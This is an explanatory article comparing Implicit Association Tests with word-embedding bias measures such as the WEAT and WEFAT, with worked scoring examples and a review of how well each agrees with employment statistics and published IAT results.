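# Implicit association tests and word-embedding bias measures: how well each agrees with outside data, and where each is weaker

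## How each test turns associations into a number

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) is a timed sorting task that social psychologists use to measure how strongly people associate one category with another, such as women with family or flowers with pleasant things. Participants press keys to sort words or pictures, and the researcher infers the association from how much faster they respond under one pairing of categories than under the other. Researchers use word-embedding bias measures to look for similar associations in text. An algorithm gives each word a position in a mathematical space based on the contexts in which the word occurs, and the researcher calculates whether, for example, women's names lie closer to words about family than men's names do.

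In two studies, embedding scores correlated more strongly with employment data than with IAT results. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) reported a correlation of 0.90 between the gender scores of 50 occupation words and the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation, 0 none). *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data* (Bhatia and Walasek, 2023) found that scores of the same kind correlated only moderately with IAT results, even though the 2017 team modelled its method on the IAT. Part of the reason for the difference is that the two correlations compare different quantities over different sets of cases.

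### An IAT, block by block

In *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) first tried the test on a preference almost everyone shares, for flowers over insects. Thirty-two psychology students sat at a computer with one forefinger on a left-hand key and the other on a right-hand key. The words came from four lists of 25: flowers (tulip, marigold), insects (wasp, horsefly), pleasant words (happy, peace) and unpleasant words (rotten, crash). Flowers and insects are the target categories, whose associations the researcher wants to know. Pleasant and unpleasant are the attribute categories, the two poles of the measurement.

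The 1998 experiment had five steps, in blocks of 50 trials. The later standard form has seven blocks. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) describe these blocks for a test about two politicians in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*. The following schedule replaces the politicians with flowers and insects.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | flowers | insects |
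| 2 | 20 | pleasant | unpleasant |
| 3 | 20 | flowers or pleasant | insects or unpleasant |
| 4 | 40 | flowers or pleasant | insects or unpleasant |
| 5 | 20 | insects | flowers |
| 6 | 20 | insects or pleasant | flowers or unpleasant |
| 7 | 40 | insects or pleasant | flowers or unpleasant |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 only teach participants which keys to use. The measurement comes from the four combined blocks, in which target words and attribute words alternate. In blocks 3 and 4, someone who likes flowers and dislikes insects can follow a single rule, with pleasant things on the left and unpleasant things on the right. In blocks 6 and 7, each key covers both pleasant and unpleasant things, so the same person slows down. The students tested in 1998 handled the compatible combination about as fast as the simple sorting tasks, and the incompatible one considerably more slowly. For flowers and insects,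 the difference between the two combinations averaged 166.8 milliseconds.

The IAT infers association from speed, on the assumption that people find it easier to sort two concepts together when they associate them strongly. Ream, Woodcock and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *Implementing multiple implicit association tests in Qualtrics*, a tutorial for running several IATs in one online survey. People can also be slow for other reasons. If participants do not know the items in one category, or find them hard to classify, that category will look weakly associated with everything. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, therefore ask researchers to choose familiar categories and words that people can sort easily.

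The order of the blocks also affects the size of the gap. Across the two topics of the 1998 experiment (the other was musical instruments against weapons), the gap averaged 223 milliseconds among students who did the compatible combination first and 129 milliseconds among those who did it second. Researchers therefore usually give half of the participants the reverse order.

An IAT score is also relative. A participant who loves flowers and is indifferent to insects can get the same score as one who is indifferent to flowers and loathes insects. A score of zero means equal speed under both pairings, but psychologists have disputed whether it also means no preference. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the neutral point on race IATs lies about half a standard deviation above zero, so the test would overstate the share of people with an implicit preference for White people by about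 30 per cent. In response, the 2021 recommendations cite a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 respondents, in which a regression line passed almost exactly through the origin, as it should if zero means no difference. That prediction comes from a particular theory of how a person's associations fit together, so the defence depends on that theory being correct.

### From response times to a D score

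When an IAT is scored as a plain difference in milliseconds, slow people get larger scores. In 2003 Greenwald and colleagues compared several scoring methods on data from a public website, including an IAT on George W. Bush and Al Gore. They ranked 5,202 strong supporters of either man by overall speed. With a simple difference of means, the slowest twentieth appeared to favour their own candidate about six times as strongly as the fastest twentieth, though there was no reason to think slower people were that much more partisan. Dividing each person's difference by the variability of their own response times reduced the ratio to 1.4. The resulting D score also agreed better with people's stated preferences than the other scores did, and it became the standard.

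The calculation for one participant goes like this:

1. Drop any trial longer than 10 seconds, and drop the participant altogether if more than a tenth of the trials are faster than 300 milliseconds, which suggests someone hitting keys at random.
2. Replace the time on each wrong answer with the mean of the correct answers in that block plus 600 milliseconds. If the program makes people correct their mistakes, the time up to the correct answer can stand instead.
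3. Subtract the mean of block 3 from the mean of block 6, and the mean of block 4 from the mean of block 7.
4. Divide each difference by the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of all the response times in its two blocks taken together.
5. Average the two quotients.

In an invented example, a participant averages 800 milliseconds in block 3 and 1,000 in block 6, with a standard deviation of 400. The difference of 200 divided by the standard deviation is 0.50. Blocks 4 and 7 average 720 and 840 with a standard deviation of 300, which gives 0.40. The participant's D score is the mean of the two results, 0.45.

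D is capitalized to distinguish it from Cohen's d, the usual effect size for a difference between two groups. Both divide a difference in means by a standard deviation. Cohen's d uses the standard deviation within the groups, while D uses the standard deviation of all trials from both conditions combined, which includes variation due to the difference between the conditions.

### From many people to one effect size

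A published IAT finding normally concerns a group. To get the group's effect size, d, the researcher divides the mean of the participants' scores by their standard deviation. In the 1998 test of flowers and insects, each score was a difference between logarithms of response times, because the D score wasn't introduced until 2003. The mean was 0.234 and the standard deviation 0.173, so d was 1.35. With differences in raw milliseconds, the same students' d was 166.8 ÷ 140.2, or 1.19. By convention, a d of 0.8 or more counts as large.

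The size of d therefore depends on how much participants vary as well as on their average effect, so a small effect that everybody shares can produce a larger d than a strong one that varies widely from person to person. It also depends on the scoring method. In the 2003 data, the race IAT yielded d = 0.82 under the 1998 scoring rules and 1.00 under the basic version of the D score, from the same 7,734 respondents.

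### Word embeddings and cosine similarity

A word embedding assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers that an algorithm learns from the words that appear nearby in text. The 2017 study used GloVe, an algorithm that Pennington, Socher and Manning published in 2014. GloVe uses only counts of how often each word occurs near each other word, not definitions. It gives every word a vector of arbitrary numbers, then repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the vectors reproduce the logarithms of the counts as closely as possible.

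Caliskan and colleagues downloaded an embedding that GloVe's developers had already built from about 840 billion words of web text, with a window of ten words for counting neighbours. It represents each of 2.2 million distinct words as a vector of 300 numbers. That is too few to store a separate count for every possible neighbour, so the algorithm has to compress, and words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. For example, lilac and peony may seldom appear in the same sentence, but both appear near garden and bloom. The compression helps the measurement. In pilot work on associations, raw co-occurrence figures gave much weaker results than the vectors did.

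GloVe embeddings are static, so each word has one fixed vector whatever the sentence. For example, "will" has the same vector whether it is used as a man's name, as a verb or to mean a legal document.

To measure how close two words are, researchers take the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For vectors x and y with n numbers each:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) ÷ (length of x × length of y)

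where the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, two at right angles 0, and two that point in opposite directions −1. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, and their cosine is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96. Doubling one of the vectors changes nothing, since only direction counts. In the 2017 method this cosine takes the place that response time has in the IAT. A single cosine between two words has no intuitive interpretation, as its users concede, and they work with differences between averages.

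### The association score and the WEAT

The basic quantity is a word's association score. Take a word w and two sets of attribute words, A (pleasant) and B (unpleasant):

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

If "rose" has a mean cosine of 0.20 with the pleasant words and 0.12 with the unpleasant ones, its association score is the difference, 0.08. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022), an introduction for social psychologists, compares such measurements to semantic differential scales, on which people rate a thing between two opposite adjectives.

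The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares the association scores of two equally large sets of target words, X (flowers) and Y (insects). Its test statistic is a difference between sums:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

The effect size uses means and divides by a standard deviation:

d = (mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y

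The word-embedding effect size is called d, but its divisor is calculated like that of the implicit association test's D score. The divisor is the spread of association scores across both sets of target words combined.

A large d could still be an accident of how vectors happen to lie in the space, as *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), a description of bias tests for European languages, points out. The WEAT therefore comes with a permutation test. The researcher pools the target words, splits them again into two equal sets in every possible way, and asks how often an arbitrary split (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) beats the real one:

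p = Pr( s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B) )

For 25 flowers and 25 insects there are about 126 trillion splits, too many to try, so researchers sample them. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), for instance, drew 100,000 random splits and counted those with a higher statistic than the original lists. The text and formulas of the 2017 test differ on two points that matter for reproducing it. The text describes swapping the attribute words, whereas the formula reshuffles the target words, as the Dutch study did. The text also counts splits that equal the observed difference, whereas the formula counts only those that exceed it.

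### A toy WEAT

An example with four words and invented association scores shows the second discrepancy. The flowers "rose" and "tulip" score 0.08 and 0.06, and the insects "wasp" and "maggot" score −0.02 and −0.06.

The flowers average 0.07 and the insects −0.04, a difference of 0.11. The four scores have a mean of 0.015. Their standard deviation is 0.057 with the population formula, which divides the sum of squared deviations by four, or 0.066 with the sample formula, which divides it by three. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a d of about 1.9 with the population formula and about 1.7 with the sample formula. The 2017 formula has only "std-dev", which could mean either. The two versions of d differ by 15 per cent with four target words and by about one per cent with 50.

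An effect size of 1.9 is enormous by the usual conventions and close to the formula's maximum of 2. The permutation test compares the real split of the four words with every possible split into two pairs. There are six, with test statistics of 0.22, 0.06, 0.02, −0.02, −0.06 and −0.22, and the real split has the highest. The strict formula counts only splits that exceed the real one, so it gives p = 0, which is far more certainty than four words can justify. Counting the real split as well gives one in six, or 0.17, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. By this count, no set of scores could give a lower p with two words a side. Three words a side allow 20 splits and a minimum p of exactly 0.05; eight a side, the number in several of the 2017 tests, allow 12,870 splits.

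Multiplying or dividing all four association scores by ten leaves d at 1.9. Because d measures how cleanly the two sets separate, a small but consistent difference can score as high as a large one. Adding 0.5 to every score also leaves d unchanged, even though the insects would then be firmly on the pleasant side too. In this respect the WEAT is a relative measure, like the IAT.

### The WEFAT

The correlation of 0.90 comes from a sister test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which needs only one set of target words. Each word w comes with a real-world quantity, such as the percentage of women in an occupation. The WEFAT first computes a normalised association score for every word:

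s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) ÷ standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all words x in A and B

Here A holds eight female words (such as "she" and "daughter") and B eight male ones (such as "he" and "son"). The difference between a target word's mean cosines with A and B is divided by the standard deviation of that word's cosines with all the attribute words, which is a different divisor from the WEAT's. In an invented example with two words on each side, "nurse" has cosines of 0.40 and 0.36 with the female words and 0.24 and 0.20 with the male ones. The means differ by 0.16 and the standard deviation of the four cosines is 0.082, so the normalised score is about 1.9.

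A linear regression then tests whether the scores predict the real-world percentages. The two don't have to agree in absolute terms. The correlation could be high even if the embedding placed every occupation on the male side, as long as occupations with more women were closer to the female end.

### What counts as a case

Each of these figures summarises variation over something, and that something changes from one to the next.

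| Figure | Cases | What one case contributes |
|---|---|---|
| D score | trials of one person | a response time |
| IAT effect size | people | a D score or other individual score |
| WEAT effect size and p-value | target words | an association score |
| WEFAT correlation | words with a known statistic | a normalised score and, for example, a percentage of women |
| Correlation across IATs | tests on different topics | an average IAT result and an embedding score |
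| Correlation across places | countries or cities | an average IAT result and a figure for the place |

The cases in the 1998 flower IAT were 32 students, while the cases in the WEAT on the same word lists are 50 words. Training the embedding on more text makes each word's vector steadier but doesn't add cases. Caliskan and colleagues describe their measurement as roughly the mean association over everyone who wrote the text, with no way to see how those writers differ from one another. The people whose writing ends up in a web crawl also don't represent any particular population. For these reasons, Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the size of a WEAT d directly with the size of an IAT d, although both are called d and often fall in the same range.

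Three terms from psychological testing describe what the checks can establish. Reliability is the consistency of a measure. For the IAT, researchers estimate it by correlating scores from parts of one sitting (internal consistency) or from two sittings of the same people (test–retest reliability). For an embedding, they can retrain the vectors or switch to another body of text and see whether the scores stay similar. Convergent validity is agreement between two measures meant to capture the same thing. Criterion validity is agreement between a measure and an external criterion, meaning independently gathered data such as labour statistics.

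The figure of 0.90 is evidence of criterion validity because it compares embedding scores for occupations with counts of the workers in them. The moderate correlation with the IAT concerns convergent validity, since the IAT is another indirect measure with errors of its own. An embedding can rank occupations almost perfectly by their share of women and still predict only moderately well how quickly people sort words about flowers, politicians or ethnic groups.

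## Embedding scores compared with occupational statistics

### The 2017 tests on occupations and names

Caliskan and colleagues applied the WEFAT to occupations and to first names. The occupations' scores had a correlation of 0.90 (p < 10⁻¹⁸) with the percentage of women in each occupation, which they took from 2015 US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures.

For names, Caliskan and colleagues used the 1990 census, the most recent figures they could find on how many men and women have each name. They chose names that both sexes use, such as Kelly, Casey and Jordan, taking the most popular in each ten-point band of the gender scale so that the list ran from mostly male to mostly female. The embedding scores of 50 names correlated with the percentage of people with each name who are women at r = 0.84. They suggest that this correlation may be lower than the one for occupations because the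 census data are old.

Both results depend on how the team prepared the words. The embedding has vectors for single words, while many BLS titles have several, so the team replaced a title such as "chemical engineer" with one word for a broader category, "engineer", and dropped the occupations for which this was impossible. As a result, a word and its percentage may not describe the same people. The final list includes "worker", "specialist", "officer" and "technician", each of which covers many different jobs. "Pathologist" probably stands for the speech-language pathologists in the BLS table, who are nearly all women, but in ordinary text a pathologist is more often a doctor who examines tissue. Such mismatches add noise, which normally lowers a correlation, so they are unlikely to have produced the 0.90. The effect of dropping occupations is harder to judge. The team dropped them because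 of the form of their titles, without regard to gender, but the 50 remaining words were prepared by hand and cover only a small part of the labour market.

Some names, such as "Will", are also ordinary words. The team averaged the vectors of all the names, measured how far each name lay from that average, and removed the 20 per cent that were least name-like. The correlation of 0.84 therefore applies to words that people use mainly as names, and it would presumably have been lower if the team had kept the ambiguous ones.

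### A lower figure from Google News

In a second test, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used a different embedding and a different formula. Their vectors came from word2vec, another algorithm for static embeddings, and from about 100 billion words of Google News. They averaged the vectors of 20 female words (such as "she", "daughter" and "aunts") into one woman vector, and those of 20 male words into one man vector. The score of an occupation with vector v, which they call the relative norm difference, is

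‖v − man‖ − ‖v − woman‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector, so that each term is a straight-line distance. If "nurse" lay 1.20 from the man vector and 1.12 from the woman vector, its score would be 0.08, on the female side. For ranking occupations it hardly matters that this formula uses distance where the WEFAT uses cosine. In the preprint of the same title, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) calculated both versions for the Google News vectors and found a correlation of 0.998 between them.

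The published paper reports r² = 0.499 between these scores and women's share of each occupation in 2015. The preprint reports 0.462, from 66 occupations. The figures differ partly because the preprint used the log odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, while the published version used the difference between the percentages of women and men. Among professional occupations alone, such as nurse, engineer and judge, the published r² is 0.595.

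### Why the two results are not directly comparable

The gap between 0.90 and 0.499 is partly due to the first being a correlation, r, and the second a squared correlation, r², which is the proportion of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. Converted to r, the published result is 0.71 and the preprint's is 0.68. The 2017 result for occupations has an r² of 0.81. The two measures are easy to confuse, and the review by Durrheim and colleagues gives the Google News result as r = .50.

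The two results still differ when expressed in the same units, at 0.90 and about 0.7, and several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Their lists of occupations share only 22 words. Many titles on the 2017 list have one clear meaning, such as "receptionist", "electrician" and "hairdresser", whereas the later list includes "judge", "guard" and "cook", which are also verbs. The WEFAT divides each word's score by the spread of that word's cosines, while the relative norm difference does not. The 2017 team used eight words for each gender, and the later team used 20.

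The difference in embeddings does not seem to explain the gap. On the 2017 word list, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between the gender scores from GloVe and those from the Google News vectors. When Garg and colleagues applied their own measure to GloVe vectors trained on Common Crawl, the web archive behind the 2017 embedding, r² fell to 0.127 (r = 0.36). With GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire text, it was 0.085 (r = 0.29). In the preprint, Garg and colleagues count both results as further validation because they are statistically significant. But both are far weaker than the headline result, and using vectors closer to the 2017 embedding widened the gap.

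Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, provide a fairer comparison because they applied seven measures to the same 104 professions. These were the 2017 measure, two versions of the Garg measure, Bommasani and Liang's own measure, and those of Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), Ethayarajh and colleagues (2019) and Manzini and colleagues (2019). They calculated each profession's score from word2vec vectors and correlated the scores with labour statistics from the 2010 census. They also correlated scores with labour statistics over time, using the average score for each decade of the twentieth century. The figures below are rank correlations for gender, which compare only the order of the cases.

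| Measure | Principal components | 104 professions, 2010 | Averages by decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, cosine | no | 0.633 | 0.758 |
| Garg and colleagues, distance | no | 0.553 | 0.127 |
| Caliskan and colleagues | no | 0.505 | 0.709 |
| Bommasani and Liang | no | 0.420 | 0.830 |
| Manzini and colleagues | yes | 0.193 | −0.648 |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | yes | 0.065 | 0.261 |
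| Bolukbasi and colleagues | yes | 0.047 | 0.261 |

On the same list of occupations, the 2017 measure does slightly worse than either version of the Garg measure. This suggests that the 0.90 correlation is due more to the choice of 50 occupations than to the formula, although the embedding, the year and the type of correlation also changed.

Three of the measures did poorly on the 2010 data, and Bommasani and Liang attribute this to principal component analysis, a technique for finding the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for instance, subtracted "he" from "she", did the same for other such pairs, and used the main direction of these differences as the gender axis. The better-performing measures average vectors or scores instead. Bommasani and Liang also give a simpler explanation for the Manzini measure's poor results. It adds a word's similarities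 to "man" and "woman", where the other measures subtract one from the other, so it can't show which of the two is closer.

Bommasani and Liang present their measure as more trustworthy than its predecessors, but for gender in 2010 it agrees less closely with occupational statistics than the other three averaging measures do. Its advantage is in the comparison over time, which has only ten cases, one for each decade.

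### Earlier decades

Garg and colleagues also used separate embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990, built by other researchers from Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. They compared each decade's scores with women's share of the same occupations at the time. The relation was statistically significant in every decade, but loose. The published paper reports an r² of at least 0.123 in every decade. In the preprint, r² ranges from 0.107 for 1990 to 0.301 for 1920, so r is between 0.33 and 0.55.

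They argue that a given score corresponds to about the same share of women whichever decade the text comes from. They show that a single regression line for all the decades (r² = 0.236) fits nearly as well as a model with an extra term for each decade (0.298). The preprint's separate regressions support this less clearly. The slope falls from 47 in 1910 to 22 in 1990, so a given difference in score went with less than half the difference in log odds by 1990. But the margins of error are wide, so the two slopes may not really differ.

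Averaged over all occupations, the scores moved towards the female side from the 1950s to the 1990s, while women's share of those occupations rose. Garg and colleagues describe the two as tracking each other closely. This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where the distance version of their measure has a correlation of only 0.127 over the decades, compared with 0.758 for the cosine version on the same data. The two versions may differ because straight-line distance depends on the lengths of the averaged man and woman vectors, and cosine doesn't. If those lengths changed between decades, every occupation's score would shift together. The ranking within a decade would stay almost the same, but averages from different decades wouldn't be comparable.

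### Ethnic groups

The results for ethnicity are weaker. Garg and colleagues used 20 surnames for each group instead of gender words, and compared the scores with each group's share of an occupation relative to White workers in 2010. For Hispanic workers r² was 0.279 (r = 0.53), and for Asian workers it was 0.065 (r = 0.25), barely significant at p = 0.041. They could not test Black Americans because their method for choosing surnames produced almost the same list for Black and White people. Bommasani and Liang, using their own measure, found a rank correlation of 0.369 for race and ethnicity in 2010.

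Surnames are a less direct indicator of a group than "she" and "he", because they belong to particular people in the news, many of whom don't work in the United States. The ten occupations closest to the Asian surnames in Google News include "physicist", "chemist" and "engineer", which fit a familiar American stereotype, but also "official" and "secretary", which may well come from reports about foreign governments. American employment figures are a poor check on associations learned from such reports.

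### Averages and newer models

Scores can correlate well with employment and still lean too far towards men or women overall, so Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, compared averages for 685 occupations. For two-word titles, they used the midpoint between the two words' vectors, which let them keep many more occupations than the 2017 team. On a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male), the occupations averaged 0.00 in the Google News embedding, 0.08 in the 2019 BLS figures and 0.15 in Google's image search results. By this measure, the text was less male than the workforce, and the images were more male. The zero point for text depends on how the researchers rescaled the scores, with the most female category at −1 and the most male at 1, but they report similar results with other rescaling methods. Their comparison of images with text also held when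 they replaced the Google News vectors with those from other models, including the language models BERT and GPT-3.

The strength of gender associations also varies between newer embedding models. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024) found that Google's bert-large placed most of the tested occupations nearer to male words, and that some of its associations, such as "mechanic" with men and "bookkeeper" with women, were among the strongest of any model compared.

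Other recent work compares labour statistics with models' outputs rather than their word vectors. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images. The researchers took the difference between a model's male and female scores for each of 40 occupations and correlated these differences with BLS figures. The rank correlation was above 0.7 for two families of models and lower but still positive for the weakest. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) examined stories that language models wrote about people in 106 occupations. Women made up more than 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in only five. The researchers compared these proportions with BLS figures and with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems.

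### Employment or stereotype

Embedding scores may follow employment for two reasons. Writers may call nurses "she" because most real nurses are women, or because they expect a nurse to be a woman even when they have no particular nurse in mind. Either would produce a high correlation, since people's expectations about jobs roughly match who does them. To separate the two, researchers also need to measure those expectations.

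Garg and colleagues compared embedding scores for 44 occupations with stereotype ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. American participants had rated how strongly each job is stereotypically associated with men or women. Taken separately, the ratings accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in embedding scores, and the gender split in employment accounted for 41 per cent. In a regression that included both, the ratings still predicted the scores (p < 10⁻⁵), but employment added nothing significant (p > 0.2). Garg and colleagues conclude in their preprint that the embedding is closer to human stereotypes than to actual participation in the workforce.

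The main text of the published version leaves out the joint regression and separately reports how the embedding scores relate to the ratings (r² = 0.655) and to employment (r² = 0.452). It keeps an analysis that predicts both the embedding scores and the ratings from employment, then correlates the errors. That correlation was 0.811, against 0.65 in the preprint. When the embedding scores a job as more female than its employment figures predict, people tend to rate it that way too.

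This is fairly good evidence that the scores reflect stereotypes beyond what the employment figures explain, but weaker evidence that employment has no separate influence. With 44 words and two predictors that overlap heavily, a regression can easily miss a modest effect. The raters were also online workers who may not represent the American public.

Some mismatches between scores and employment reflect who gets written about rather than stereotypes. In the preprint, "secretary" has the largest error in the male direction, so the embedding places it much further towards men than its workforce would suggest. People probably don't think of secretaries as men, but news text often mentions secretaries of state and defence. Bommasani and Liang found that "librarian" also leans male in Wikipedia. They explain that most librarians in Wikipedia held senior posts, such as Librarian of Congress, which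 historically went mostly to men.

Agreement with labour statistics therefore means different things depending on what the scores are for. If a researcher wants to estimate the make-up of a workforce from text, for a period or place without a census, employment is the right criterion and a higher correlation is better. If the aim is to measure stereotypes, employment is only a stand-in, and people's ratings are the better check. Where stereotypes and employment differ, even a perfect measure of stereotypes would have a correlation with employment below 1. In either case, a clear correlation shows that the scores are not just accidents of the vector space.

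The same data can also count as biased or unbiased, depending on the reference. Bommasani and Liang define bias as a departure from a reference that the researcher has to state. An embedding that reproduced the employment figures exactly would be biased for every job with an uneven workforce if the reference were an equal association with men and women, but unbiased if the reference were the workforce itself. Caliskan and colleagues call the associations with occupations and names "veridical", meaning true to the facts, and distinguish them from prejudice about race or gender.

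### IAT scores beside employment shares

A close counterpart to the WEFAT would need a separate IAT for each of several dozen occupations, and would compare the average score for each occupation with its share of women. The nearest large data set covers science as a whole. In *On the gender–science stereotypes held by scientists*, Smyth and Nosek (2015) analysed data from 176,935 Americans with at least some college education who had taken an online IAT measuring how strongly they associated science with men and liberal arts with women. Participants also reported how strongly they associated science with men or women.

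Smyth and Nosek expected both stereotypes to be weaker among people from fields with many women. Women made up half or more of recent graduates and employed scientists in biology and the health sciences, but generally less than a third in computing, engineering and the physical sciences. The scores below are in standard deviations from zero, and a higher score means a stronger association of science with men.

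| Participants' field | Women in the field | IAT, women | IAT, men | Stated, women | Stated, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health sciences | half or more | 0.73 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| Biological sciences | half or more | 0.35 | 1.18 | 0.58 | 1.07 |
| Computing | under a third | 0.74 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Engineering, mathematics, physical sciences | under a third | 0.39 | 1.21 | 0.88 | 1.39 |

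The stated stereotypes fit the prediction, as both women and men associated science with men more strongly if they came from a field with few women. The IAT scores did not fit it. Women in computing and in the health sciences had almost identical average scores despite the different shares of women in their fields, and men's scores barely varied. Among women, implicit stereotypes were instead weakest in the groups where the most women called scientific knowledge an extremely important personal goal, which were biology (66 per cent) and engineering and the physical sciences (57 per cent). The figures for the health sciences and computing were 42 and 34 per cent.

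The participants were volunteers who chose the topic on a public website, and each was measured at only one point in time, so the data can't show whether working in a field changes anyone's associations. Smyth and Nosek related the make-up of a person's own field to that person's view of science in general, while the WEFAT relates the make-up of an occupation to the associations of its name. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that scores on an IAT about nurses or engineers would follow employment. Between countries, average scores on the same IAT do vary with women's share of science students. Smyth and Nosek's result does show that a person's IAT score can depend on their own sex and their attachment to a subject, neither of which appears in labour statistics.

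## The 2017 embedding tests compared with the published IAT results

The 2017 study mainly tested whether an embedding contains the associations that psychologists had already measured with the IAT, and the comparison with employment figures was secondary. Caliskan and colleagues looked for IATs that measured attitudes in society at large rather than in a subgroup, used words instead of pictures, and came with full word lists. They found eight and ran a WEAT on each, leaving out names that were too rare in the training text.

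In the table, a positive d means that the first group of target words is more closely associated with the first group of attribute words. The last column gives the results when the team repeated the tests on a second embedding.

| Target words | Attribute words | IAT participants | Words in the WEAT (target + attribute) | IAT d | WEAT d, GloVe | WEAT d, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 50 + 50 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
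| Musical instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 50 + 50 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European-American, African-American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 26 | 64 + 50 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Men's, women's names | career, family | 38,797 | 16 + 16 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics, arts | male, female terms | 28,108 | 16 + 16 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | male, female terms | 91 | 16 + 16 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
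| Mental, physical disease | temporary, permanent | 135 | 12 + 14 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young, old people's names | pleasant, unpleasant | 42,641 | 16 + 16 | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The original table has two more rows with no matching IAT effect size, because they use names from a field experiment in which nobody took an IAT. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European-American names were 50 per cent more likely to be offered an interview. In the GloVe embedding, those names were also closer to pleasant words, with a d of 1.50 using one list of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 using another. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier version of the 2017 paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016)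 had to assume that closeness to pleasant words could stand for an invitation to interview.

### Agreement in direction

In all eight tests, the GloVe embedding gave a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the published IAT result. The largest p-value was 0.018, for the mathematics and arts test. If each direction were a coin toss, all eight would match once in 256 tries.

The directions were easier to predict than a coin toss, though, since most people could guess that flowers would come out as more pleasant than insects. Every IAT in the set had also shown a sizeable effect (at least 0.72), so the comparison can't tell us whether the embedding would show no effect where people show none.

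One of the eight pairs also compares two different things. The IAT figure for mathematics and arts comes from *Harvesting Implicit Group Attitudes and Beliefs From a Demonstration Web Site* (Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald, 2002), which analysed tests that visitors had taken on a public website. The paper lists this IAT as an attitude test, meaning that it measured how much people liked mathematics compared with the arts. The WEAT in the same row measures whether mathematics words lie closer to male terms and arts words to female ones. The nearest match on the website was an IAT that paired male and female terms with science and the liberal arts, with a d of 0.72. Its result is also in the same direction as the WEAT's, so the general finding still holds, but strictly only seven of the table's pairs match.

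### No agreement in size

The 2017 paper doesn't correlate the IAT and GloVe effect sizes (d). Their correlation across all eight tests, calculated from the paper's figures, is about −0.14, so tests with larger effects in people did not tend to have larger effects in the embedding.

Much of this comes from a single row, the association of men with career and women with family, which has the smallest IAT effect of the eight and the largest WEAT effect. Without that row, the correlation is 0.53. Leaving out the mismatched mathematics test instead gives −0.57, and leaving out both gives 0.08. The confidence interval is also very wide because there are so few cases. These eight tests give no evidence that the two measures agree about effect size, but they do not show that the measures disagree in general.

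The career result shows how the two kinds of d can differ. Website visitors were on average 95 milliseconds slower under the unexpected pairing, but the standard deviation between people was 133 milliseconds, which makes d 0.72. Men and women scored much alike (0.66 and 0.76), so the low figure doesn't come from averaging opposite results for the two sexes. The embedding test compares names instead of people. It uses eight men's names, such as John and Kevin, and eight women's names, such as Amy and Lisa, and its d is higher because the association scores of the two groups hardly overlap.

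Four of the tests are evaluative, meaning that they use pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes. They cover flowers, instruments, ethnic names, and young and old people's names. The correlation for these tests is 0.26, a figure that Bhatia and Walasek also report, so the embedding scores account for about 7 per cent (0.26 squared) of the variation in the IAT effects. Bhatia and Walasek raised the correlation to 0.58 with a model they had fitted to people's ratings of how positive words are, but this figure is also based on only four data points.

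### The repetition with word2vec

Caliskan and colleagues repeated the tests with word2vec vectors trained on Google News to check that their results did not depend on one embedding. Six of the eight effects barely changed. The two that fell both involve names. The effect for European-American and African-American names dropped from 1.41 to 0.58, and the effect for young and old people's names dropped from 1.21 to −0.08. The second result is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.57), since more than half of all random splits of the names would give a larger effect.

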